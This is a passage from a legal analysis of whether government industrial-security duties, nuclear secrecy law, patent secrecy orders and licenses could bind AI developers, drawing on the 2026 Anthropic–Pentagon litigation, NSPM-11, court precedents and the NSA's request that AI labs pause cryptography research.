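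The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful and the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other 2–1 on September 25. That ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on defense contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*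 that the full court would probably grant one.

A supply chain designation addresses the risk that someone could sabotage or subvert a government system through a supplier's product, while a facility clearance determines whether the supplier may see classified information. The department cleared Anthropic when Anthropic's terms already included the disputed restrictions, and Anthropic said on March 9, after the designation, that its staff still had their clearances. It is unclear whether the facility clearance is still in force.

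But if a lab in this position lost all its classified work, the security agreement would still bind it until it had given up its classified material, including its copies of any weights it had trained on Secret data. Once DCSA closed the facility clearance, the reviews, foreign ownership measures, insider threat program and special reporting duties would end too.

The commercial weights would lose whatever indirect protection the program gave them but remain just as attractive to a foreign intelligence service. The government could therefore end up with less oversight of a lab it distrusted, though the loss would be modest because that oversight never covered the weights directly. Other classified work could also let the lab keep its clearance. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, after the designation.

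A presidential memorandum has since made other developers more likely to face the same situation. Section 3(b) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, requires the heads of national security agencies to direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memo's policies. This applies as far as the law allows and includes contracts on which the companies are only subcontractors. Agencies may end a contract for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for the government's convenience. They can grant waivers of up to one year where a relationship is necessary for national security, but must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

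Under one of the policies, no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the termination rule as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and notes that many see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. But the restriction on technical control could also affect a company with more permissive terms. OpenAI, for example, runs and updates the safety filters on its classified deployment, while Anthropic could not access its models once they were installed. Whether OpenAI's filters conflict with the policy would depend on what they can block and what the government has approved.

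Section 3(b) does not require a company to keep any NISP protections after its contracts end. A waiver would postpone the problem, because the company would still need its clearance for the classified work that continued. To protect commercial AI more generally, section 4(c) of the memo directs officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies and offer them threat intelligence, help vetting staff and better data center security. A lab could accept that help after losing its last classified contract, but the memo would not require it to.

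## Could a president extend the order to companies with no federal tie?

A president probably could not extend the order to companies with no federal tie unless Congress authorized it. A president can amend the order at any time, but an executive order binds a private company only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president power over what the company does. No court appears to have ruled on security duties for a company with no federal tie, so the answer has to be inferred from cases about steel mills, security clearances and government contractors.

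Cedar, a third hypothetical AI developer, sells only to the public and has never had a federal contract, license or grant. The president amends the order to cover every developer of advanced AI models. When DCSA then instructs Cedar to disclose its foreign investors, admit inspectors and vet the engineers who can copy its weights, Cedar refuses and sues.

### The powers the order cites

An executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power delegated by Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. In the National Archives text, the NISP order cites the Constitution and names four statutes.

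The Atomic Energy Act is the strongest of these because its secrecy rules can apply to people who have signed no agreement. But those rules cover nuclear information, and Cedar's weights are valuable for other reasons.

The National Security Act of 1947 organized the defense and intelligence agencies, and Congress later added provisions on whom the government trusts with its own classified information. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of Director of National Intelligence, and its security clearance provisions also concern access to the government's own secrets. The order cites the Federal Advisory Committee Act because the order sets up an advisory committee.

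None of the four statutes the order cites gives the president a general power to inspect a company that holds no government secrets. To regulate Cedar under the order's existing authorities, the president would have to rely on the Constitution.

### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize and run most of the country's steel mills, a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman.

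Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court, reproduced in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, held that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure of the steel mills. Black found no authority for it in the president's command of the armed forces. He also wrote that the president's power to execute the laws "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker".

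Judges now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, tied the president's power to the position that Congress had taken:

- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
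- If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the president's power to seize the steel mills at its lowest ebb because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such a crisis. One was a Defense Production Act procedure that the government had dismissed as too cumbersome and slow. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes.

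In Cedar's case, the government would argue that Congress has left the question open, since no statute sets general security rules for private model weights. Cedar would reply that Congress has passed laws on nuclear secrets, exports and foreign investment, and chose each time which companies to cover and what those companies had to do. The government probably has the stronger argument, because Congress did not reject security duties for AI developers in any of those laws in the way that it rejected seizure.

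Even so, the president would need some constitutional power, and Jackson read the military power narrowly within the United States. He thought the Constitution did not make the president commander in chief "of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

Security duties are milder than a seizure because Cedar would keep its buildings, managers and profits, and a judge might well give that some weight. But Justice Black objected that Truman had set a policy and then directed officials to enforce it, as a legislature would. An order setting vetting rules for AI developers would have the same flaw.

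### The engineer who lost his clearance

The Supreme Court considered the NISP's predecessor in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). The challenger, William Greene, was an aeronautical engineer and general manager of ERCO, which built flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. ERCO had signed a security agreement much like today's DD Form 441, promising to follow the Defense Department's industrial security manual.

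In April 1953 the secretary of the Navy decided, without a hearing, that Greene should lose access to the Navy's secrets. Officials suspected him of Communist associations, many of which he attributed to his former wife and her friends. ERCO had no work for a general manager who was barred from its plant, so it dismissed him. His pay fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400 as an architectural draftsman. He got a hearing the following year but could not question the people who had informed on him. Even the board members who decided such cases normally relied on investigators' summaries and did not know the informants' names.

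The Court ruled for Greene on narrow grounds. The government conceded that no statute explicitly authorized the program. Chief Justice Earl Warren found that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly approved a procedure under which people could lose their jobs without being able to confront their accusers. Warren readily accepted that the department could run a clearance program with that safeguard. The Court left open whether the president had inherent authority to create such a program.

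President Eisenhower responded eight months later with Executive Order 10865. Under the White House's *Safeguarding Classified Information Within Industry* (1960), a person who may lose a clearance normally receives written reasons and can reply, appear in person, bring a lawyer and cross-examine adverse witnesses. The order makes some exceptions, including for confidential informants. A department head can also bypass the entire procedure, but must personally decide to do so and find that following it would endanger national security. The 1993 order replaced the parts of Eisenhower's order that dealt with agencies' industrial security rules but kept the hearing rights.

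Government lawyers could take some encouragement from this, because Warren asked for explicit authorization from either the president or Congress, and Eisenhower supplied it alone. If the only objection to covering Cedar were that the present order doesn't mention AI developers, the president could fix that by amending it. But Greene's job depended on access to the Navy's secrets, and his employer had agreed to the manual. Eisenhower was setting terms for sharing the government's own information, which Cedar has neither received nor requested.

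### A contractor order and a company without a contract

The government might instead try to treat Cedar as part of its supply chain. Presidents have long used federal purchasing to pursue wider aims. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965 and President Trump revoked in 2025, prohibited federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take affirmative action. Two cases about that order show how far a contractor rule can extend.

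In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing reports it had filed under the order. Labor Department rules allowed the release, but the Supreme Court held that they lacked the force of law, in part because none of the statutes that might support the order contemplated the rules. In *Liberty Mutual Insurance Company v. Friedman*, Phillips (1981) drew a general test from the case, under which Congress's grant of authority need not be specific, but a court must be able to conclude reasonably that it contemplates the rule. Adding AI developers to the operating manual, a federal regulation, would therefore not by itself bind Cedar. The Defense Department would also have to trace the new rule to a statute.

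Judge Phillips was writing for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about Liberty Mutual, which had no federal contract. The company sold workers' compensation insurance to businesses that did, but it had never signed a contract containing the antidiscrimination clauses. In 1977 an official told Liberty Mutual that it was a subcontractor anyway, because every state required employers to provide the coverage, so contractors needed it to do their federal work.

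The court agreed that the Labor Department's definition of a subcontract covered the insurance, but held that no statute authorized the government to apply the order to Liberty Mutual. The most likely source of authority was the Procurement Act of 1949, which allows presidents to set policies for "economical and efficient" federal purchasing. Phillips required a reasonably close connection between that purpose and the duty imposed. In an earlier case about federally funded construction, officials had held hearings and found that unions were keeping minority workers out of six trades, which could raise costs and delay projects. Nobody had made comparable findings about insurers or worked out how much of the price of federal contracts went to their premiums.

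Cedar is at least as far from federal procurement as Liberty Mutual was. Some of its subscribers may be federal contractors, but that is true of most large software companies. Birch would have a harder time claiming that distance, because it supplies a tool directly to an aircraft maker with government work. Liberty Mutual also argued that the government could not impose contract terms on a company that had never consented to them, but the court did not need to decide that point.

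### The vaccine mandate for contractors

Courts have since disagreed about how much a president can demand even from contractors. In 1979, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order by President Carter that made contractors certify compliance with voluntary wage and price guidelines. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, available from Midpage, the court found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the program and economical purchasing. President Biden relied on the same act in September 2021, when he ordered agencies to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees.

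Three appeals courts ruled against Biden's vaccine mandate for federal contractors. The Sixth Circuit, the first to consider it, split 2–1 and worried that the government's theory would leave no limit on a president's authority over contractors' workers, according to Federal News Network's *Appeals court deals another blow to contractor vaccine mandate*. The Fifth Circuit objected that the president was claiming the power to make a health decision for one-fifth of the country's employees, according to Defense Daily's *Fifth Circuit Rules in Favor of States, Finds Biden's COVID-19 Contractor Order*. The Eleventh Circuit refused to rely on the act's statement of purpose and looked for a clear grant of power (Haws, Harutyunyan and Bhabha, 2022).

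These courts read the act as covering the process of contracting, not as allowing a president to make the contractors themselves more efficient, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President’s Procurement Power* (2024). They also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for the executive branch to decide matters of great economic or political significance.

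The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023, holding that the doctrine did not apply and that the mandate fell within the president's authority, according to JD Supra. The mandate expired the next month, before the government had enforced it. That made the Supreme Court very unlikely to settle the dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vax Mandate Orders Muddy President’s Procurement Act Authority* (2023). The Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the case was moot.

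Courts also disagreed over another Biden order, which set a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled against it that November, and the Fifth Circuit upheld it in February 2025. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits had each taken the opposite position in the vaccine cases, so a president could not easily predict how a court would treat a new security rule for contractors.

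None of this would cover Cedar, because every version of the argument applies only to companies that do business with the government. The one indirect route would be for the president to forbid federal contractors to buy from AI developers that do not follow certain security rules. This would put commercial pressure on Cedar without placing it under any legal duty. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, called such a condition novel and aggressive but thought it would probably survive in court. That looks optimistic for the circuits that rejected the vaccine mandate.

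### The case for a wider power

The best argument for the president begins with *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case about a laborer who lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of the denial. The Court traced the president's authority over access to national security information to the Constitution and wrote that this authority "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

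A model that can break into American computer networks may be more dangerous in a rival's hands than most documents marked Secret. Government lawyers could argue that if the president can protect those documents without a statute, it makes little sense to deny the same power over the model just because private investors paid for it. They could also distinguish the steel case because it grew out of a domestic labor dispute, while the new rules would be meant to stop foreign spies. In that case, Jackson was willing to allow the president "the widest latitude" in commanding force against the outside world.

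But *Egan* was about secrets the government already held. Anyone who wants to see them has to accept the government's terms, and can avoid those terms by not asking. Justice Tom Clark, who dissented in Greene's case, said nobody has a constitutional right to the government's military secrets. That is a good reason to let the Navy turn Cedar away, but not to let it tell Cedar how to run a business Cedar built with its own money.

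Judges who defer to the executive on national security accept its view of how serious a danger is, but they still have to ask where its power to respond comes from. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills even though it did not dispute that weapons production needed steel. The September 2026 ruling that upheld the Pentagon's supply chain designation of Anthropic accepted the government's view of the risk, but it rested on a statute about what the government buys.

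### Statutes the president could use instead

A president who feared the theft of Cedar's weights would do better to use powers that Congress has already granted. Bullock and colleagues surveyed these powers for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. They concluded that existing law could not support a complete federal system for tracking and licensing advanced AI, but that several statutes could support parts of one.

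**The Defense Production Act**, a Korean War law, comes closest to supporting NISP-style duties. Section 705 allows the president to collect information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In October 2023 President Biden used the act in Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report who possessed their weights and how they protected them. A developer like Cedar could have come under that requirement without any contract, but it would only have had to describe its security, not meet a minimum standard, vet staff or admit inspectors.

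Bullock and colleagues thought the main legal objections to this were weak, although they found an indefinite duty to report unusual because officials had mostly used the power for one-time industry surveys. They also cited President George H. W. Bush's October 1992 remark that using section 705 to survey companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. Bush signed the order creating the NISP ten weeks later. Nobody had challenged Biden's reporting rule in court by the time President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

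The act also allows the president to give government orders priority and to allocate materials. In theory, officials could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that met a security standard. Bullock and colleagues called such a use unprecedented, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the defense department had threatened to invoke the act in their dispute over Claude. Any plan based on the act also depends on Congress continuing to renew it.

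The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** lets the president regulate or block transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency that arises largely abroad. A president might use it to stop a foreign fund from buying shares in Cedar, or to make Cedar's foreign sales conditional on better security. The act would not cover Cedar's decision to hire an American engineer in California. It also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify. The Supreme Court has enforced the act's limits, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) that it does not authorize tariffs.

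In a war or national emergency, Section 606(c) of the Communications Act lets the president close or take control of certain devices that emit radio waves. Bullock and colleagues thought this definition might cover many of the computers used for AI. No president has ever used the section, and a power to shut down a data center would be poorly suited to getting its staff vetted.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more skeptical about relying on existing law. They argue that authority must come from Congress and cite two recent Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal because the agency could not show clear authorization for it. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher see the Defense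 Production Act as a way to increase the supply of critical goods, and they doubt that it can restrict model weights, which are hardly scarce because anyone who has them can copy them.

Bullock and colleagues disagree with part of this. They consider security and safety testing a normal part of making a sophisticated product, so they see no conflict between the act's focus on production and questions about how developers protect their models. Their argument is persuasive for reporting requirements, but a power to ask questions would be much harder to extend to a permanent system of inspections and ownership limits.

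Mark and Scher focused mainly on rules that would stop companies from releasing models or publishing research. Security duties would restrict Cedar less, because it could secure its weights and still sell access to the model. A court might therefore accept a narrow security rule more readily than a ban on release. But vetting, inspection and limits on foreign ownership across a whole industry would probably still raise a major question, and none of these statutes clearly authorizes all three.

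### What an amended order could do alone

The president can direct the executive branch, so an amended order could change how agencies deal with AI developers. It could require agencies to look for developers that need classified threat information for a government project, and to share more unclassified warnings with other developers. It could have the Commerce Department survey developers' security under section 705, while that power remains in force. It could also have agencies seek stronger security terms in their contracts, within the uncertain limits of the Procurement Act.

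The president might also try to extend the operating manual to the commercial weights of companies that are already cleared. Alder has agreed to follow revisions of the manual once it has notice of them. But it could object that it agreed to protect only classified information, or it could finish its classified work and leave the program. A heavy new duty might therefore lead some of the developers that the government can already inspect to leave.

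Cedar has no agreement with the government that the president could revise. The president could delete the requirement in section 203(f) of the order that inspections be based on a contract, license, grant or regulation. That would remove a limit Bush placed on executive branch officials, but it would not give those officials a right to enter Cedar's offices. They would also have little to threaten Cedar with, since it has no clearance to lose and only Congress can create a federal crime or authorize civil fines.

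The same duties would be much easier to defend in court if a statute authorized them. Black wrote that Congress's power to adopt policies like Truman's was "beyond question", and Jackson would have given a seizure under an act of Congress the strongest presumptions in its favor. On Mark and Scher's reading of the major questions doctrine, the statute would have to make clear that the agency's authority extended to the security measures, though it would not have to spell out each one. For Cedar, it would have to clearly cover private model weights and the vetting, inspections and ownership limits meant to protect them.

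Cedar could still raise constitutional objections, such as that a particular inspection was an unreasonable search. A free speech claim would be weaker. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They worry more about delay, because an agency can need up to 208 days to get approval to send companies a new set of questions. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from that process and some other usual rulemaking steps.

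## Which laws impose secrecy on a company that has signed nothing?

Two federal laws can make a company keep information secret even if it has never signed anything with the government. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information, including some that private companies produce. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions described in patent applications. Either could affect Cedar, the hypothetical AI developer with no federal tie, but only by restricting what it may disclose about particular subjects. Where neither law applies, the government has sometimes asked researchers to withhold information. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly made such a request to AI companies in 2026.

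### Nuclear information is secret from the start

Unlike other classified information, nuclear information is restricted as soon as it exists, without an official's decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition does not depend on who created the data or who paid for the work, so lawyers often describe such information as "born secret".

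The government has applied this to private research. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a laser process that Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed for enriching uranium. The executive order that governs ordinary classification would have required the government to own or control the information first.

The act's main criminal provision applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or not, and passes it on intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that this will be the result. A lesser offense, which requires no such intent, covers disclosure by officials, government contractors, licensees and their staff. Cedar would therefore face a narrower set of criminal rules than a nuclear contractor would. But the government can also ask a court for an injunction, and in 1979 it got one against a magazine.

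### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public material, toured weapons plants and interviewed scientists, but never had access to classified documents. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article and sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and asked the editors to remove them. The editors refused, and the government sued.

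In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed material. He accepted that much of Morland's information was already public but found that the article also contained concepts that were not. An order that stops speech before it happens, known as a prior restraint, is normally very hard to justify under the First Amendment. Warren thought this one was justified because the possible consequences of a mistake included nuclear war.

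The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out similar ideas, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

The case shows that a judge may enforce the act against people who have signed nothing and seen no government secrets. But the case is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because the appeals court never ruled and no higher court has decided whether the government can constitutionally restrict nuclear information that private people work out themselves. The injunction was also narrow. The magazine's lawyers needed clearances to read some of the government's filings, but nobody vetted the magazine's staff or asked who owned its shares.

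### Permits to use nuclear secrets

A company that wants the government's nuclear information for its own business can apply to the Department of Energy for an access permit. Applying is voluntary, but the permit is one of the few arrangements in which a company takes on detailed security duties without selling anything to the government.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a permit applicant names its directors and principal officers, gives their citizenship, and says whether any foreign interest controls it. Foreign corporations cannot apply. For most Confidential data, the company need only show a potential use for the information. For Secret data, it has to show a need and explain the project. A permit normally lasts two years, and the company pays the department's charges for vetting the company's staff.

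Before anyone can read the data under the permit, the company must submit written procedures for protecting it and training employees, and the Department of Energy must approve them, according to the department's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* (2017). Employees need their own access authorizations, based on background investigations. The company also prepares a security plan with a floor plan of the area where it will handle the material, and officials survey the site before approving it. The rules, in 10 CFR Part 1016, also cover storage, computers, reports and inspections, much as the operating manual does for cleared companies.

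Suppose Cedar wanted to use Confidential data from the department to train a model to design better reactor fuel. It could apply for a permit based on that commercial plan. The security rules would then cover the data and probably any model that could reproduce it, for the same reasons that apply to Alder's model trained on Secret reports. They would not cover Cedar's main commercial model if Cedar kept it separate.

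Few companies have held these permits; the Department of Energy put the historical number at between zero and five. Permits exclude Top Secret information and anything about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. An AI developer therefore could not use one to get the information it would need to check whether its model's answers about how to build a bomb are correct.

### If a model works out a nuclear secret

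A capable model might produce Restricted Data without being given any. It could combine published physics papers in a new way, as Morland combined interviews and encyclopedia articles, and describe a working part of a weapon. Since the definition covers "all data" on the subject, that description could be Restricted Data even if no person had written it before.

Cedar might not know that this had happened. Its engineers could not compare the answer with the government's secrets, and officials generally avoid confirming whether a public statement about nuclear weapons is correct. A wrong answer could look as convincing to the engineers as a right one. A developer worried about nuclear weapons therefore has good reason to ask the government to test its model.

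If officials learned of the answer, they could ask Cedar to delete it and block similar ones. If Cedar refused, they could seek an injunction like the one against *The Progressive*, perhaps to stop the company from releasing the model. Their case would be stronger if the model reliably gave correct weapons designs than if it had produced one suggestive paragraph. A criminal case would be harder, because a prosecutor would have to prove that Cedar intended to help a foreign nation or injure the United States, or had reason to believe the answer would do so. That would be easier to prove if Cedar had ignored an official warning.

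The legal status of the weights is less clear. If they could reproduce a weapon design on request, the government could argue that they contained Restricted Data and that Cedar could not give copies to anyone without authorization. Cedar would reply that the weights contained a general ability to reason about physics, and that the data came into existence only when somebody asked for it. No court appears to have considered this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review, classification and marking of classified information* requires a company with an access permit to classify and mark any Restricted Data it generates. Cedar has no permit, so the permit rules would not govern how it stores the model or who can have access to it.

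The act would not help with a model that was dangerous because it could hack or design viruses. Bullock and colleagues thought it "somewhat unlikely" that the government would use the act to oversee advanced AI without new legislation.

Congress could write a similar law for AI. Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for letting agencies classify dangerous AI research, including research done outside government. They also think such a law would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government could show this more easily for a bomb design than for a faster way to train language models, because the harm from a training method would depend on what somebody later built with it.

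### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act could reach a wider range of AI research than the Atomic Energy Act because it covers inventions in any field. The patent office shows applications that might affect national security to the Departments of Defense and Energy and other designated agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret, even if the government did not fund the work and owns no part of it.

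An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the danger remains. The applicant can appeal to the secretary of commerce. Someone who knowingly discloses the invention in breach of an order can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison. The applicant cannot avoid an order by filing abroad first, because an invention made in the United States needs a foreign-filing license until six months after the American filing.

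The office uses three types of order:

- **Type I** is for unclassified technology that is subject to export controls. The applicant can file for patents in certain friendly countries and share the invention for some legitimate business purposes.
- **Type II** is for information that is classified or could be, where the applicant has a current DD Form 441. The applicant then handles the invention under the operating manual and can share it with cleared people who need to know about it.
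- **Type III** is the general order, for cases where neither of the others fits. The applicant may not tell anyone new without permission, although the office often attaches a permit that relaxes this.

Suppose Alder and Cedar each invent a training method that makes models much better at breaking ciphers, and both apply for patents. Alder has signed DD Form 441, so it could receive a Type II order and use the vetted staff and procedures it already has. Cedar would probably receive a Type III order. Cedar might then need permission to explain the method to a newly hired engineer, but the order would not put it into the NISP.

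An applicant can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. Lost earnings are hard to prove for a product that nobody was allowed to see. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, companies with nuclear access permits give up the right to compensation for inventions that result from their access.

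Roughly 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s. Most were renewals, and the patent office typically added about a hundred new ones a year, out of several hundred thousand patent applications. Most of the orders' subjects are secret, so it is hard to tell from the totals how many concern AI.

The act doesn't reach model weights because nobody has to patent them. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works, which doesn't suit a company whose advantage depends on keeping its weights private. Cedar can treat its weights as a trade secret and never send them to the patent office. If it applied for a patent on its training method, a secrecy order would cover what the application described. The order would bar Cedar from revealing the method, perhaps even by publishing a model that disclosed it, but would not require inspections of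 the data center where Cedar kept the weights.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

Researchers have also kept dangerous work secret by agreement among themselves. In 1940, before the United States had an atomic bomb program, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld several papers from publication. According to a history cited by Mark and Scher, one of these papers reported a measurement suggesting that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement badly and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Publishing the American result might have corrected their mistake.

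Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, produced a longer dispute. The NSA and its foreign counterparts did most of the serious research until the 1970s, when academics began to publish strong methods of their own. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that an upcoming conference might break weapons export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. At MIT, the inventors of RSA, which became one of the most widely used forms of encryption, delayed mailing copies of their paper while the university took legal advice.

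The next year the patent office imposed two secrecy orders on inventors with no classified work. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device. The other went to a Seattle group led by Carl Nicolai that had invented a voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government lifted them within months.

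The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group with the agency's support. In 1981 the group recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the cryptographers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the restraint was unnecessary and would damage research.

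Many researchers took part, and the NSA objected to only a small share of the papers. Other researchers ignored the system. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Neither Xerox nor the NSA could do much about it after that.

### The NSA's request to AI companies

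On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not name the algorithms. They urged a faster move to newer methods that should also resist quantum computers.

The government had been discussing the work with the companies since the summer, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The *New York Times* reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. A Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) added Google, which its two anonymous sources said had almost completely stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting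 since October. VandeHei, however, found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

The companies have confirmed less than this. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also promised more safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The statement does not mention a pause and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

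This was a change from July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two new attacks. One significantly weakened a proposed digital signature scheme and the other worked on a reduced version of a common cipher, but neither affected any system in use. The unpublished findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so there is a much better reason to keep them secret while users switch away from it.

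It is hard to find a law that would have compelled the companies to stop. Their discoveries are not about nuclear technology, and the companies have not said that they applied for patents. Findings from a company's own tests would normally fail the ownership and control condition for classification, however dangerous the NSA considered them. Anything secret that the NSA told the researchers in return would normally meet that condition. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, people who know about the findings are "sworn to secrecy". He says those who go public are cut off from further information, which could deter a cryptographer without any threat of prosecution.

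The NSA may want something firmer. It has shared proposals with companies that include requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limiting what customers can do with the models, and giving the agency a first look at any significant findings, according to Geo News. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would cause difficulties for companies that employ foreign cryptographers, who might lose access to their own work. A company outside the NISP would also lack the usual way of getting its staff cleared.

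If the government tried to impose such rules on unwilling companies, it could expect a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. A federal district court agreed that the rules were a prior restraint on speech, as Mark and Scher recount, but the case ended without a binding decision from a higher court. A company that already kept its results private by choice would have a weaker objection than Bernstein's, at least until it wanted to publish.

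The 1981 review dealt with finished papers by hundreds of independent academics. The 2026 request concerned the research itself, and the NSA needed the cooperation of only a few companies, all of which had other business with the government to protect. A pause is probably easier to arrange under those conditions, but it does not stop researchers elsewhere. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

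A pause would not protect the models that made the discoveries either. A spy who copied the weights could use the model to look for the same weaknesses again, without stealing any research notes. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work, and points out that the labs are responsible for their own security. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they chose the measures themselves. Like clearances under the NISP, those the NSA is considering might not cover the engineers who run the servers.

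## Could a federal license carry such duties?

A federal license can carry security duties much like those of the NISP, even if the company that holds it never sees classified information. An agency that issues licenses can turn down a company that rejects its terms, whereas the NSA apparently had to ask AI companies to hold back their cryptography research. However, an AI developer needs no license to train a model or sell access to it in the United States, so the government would have to attach the duties to a license that the developer wants for some other reason.

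Whether a license could bind Cedar, which has no federal tie, depends on three questions:

- Does the licensed activity require access to classified information? If so, the company needs a facility clearance and the NISP itself applies.
- If not, does the statute behind the license let the agency impose security conditions?
- Does the company need the license badly enough to accept them?

### Nuclear licenses

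The clearest examples of the order's "licensees" are companies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses to run reactors or process nuclear fuel. Some of them need classified information, for instance about enriching uranium, although they may sell nothing to the government. The NRC oversees their security itself, under rules based on both the Atomic Energy Act and the 1993 order.

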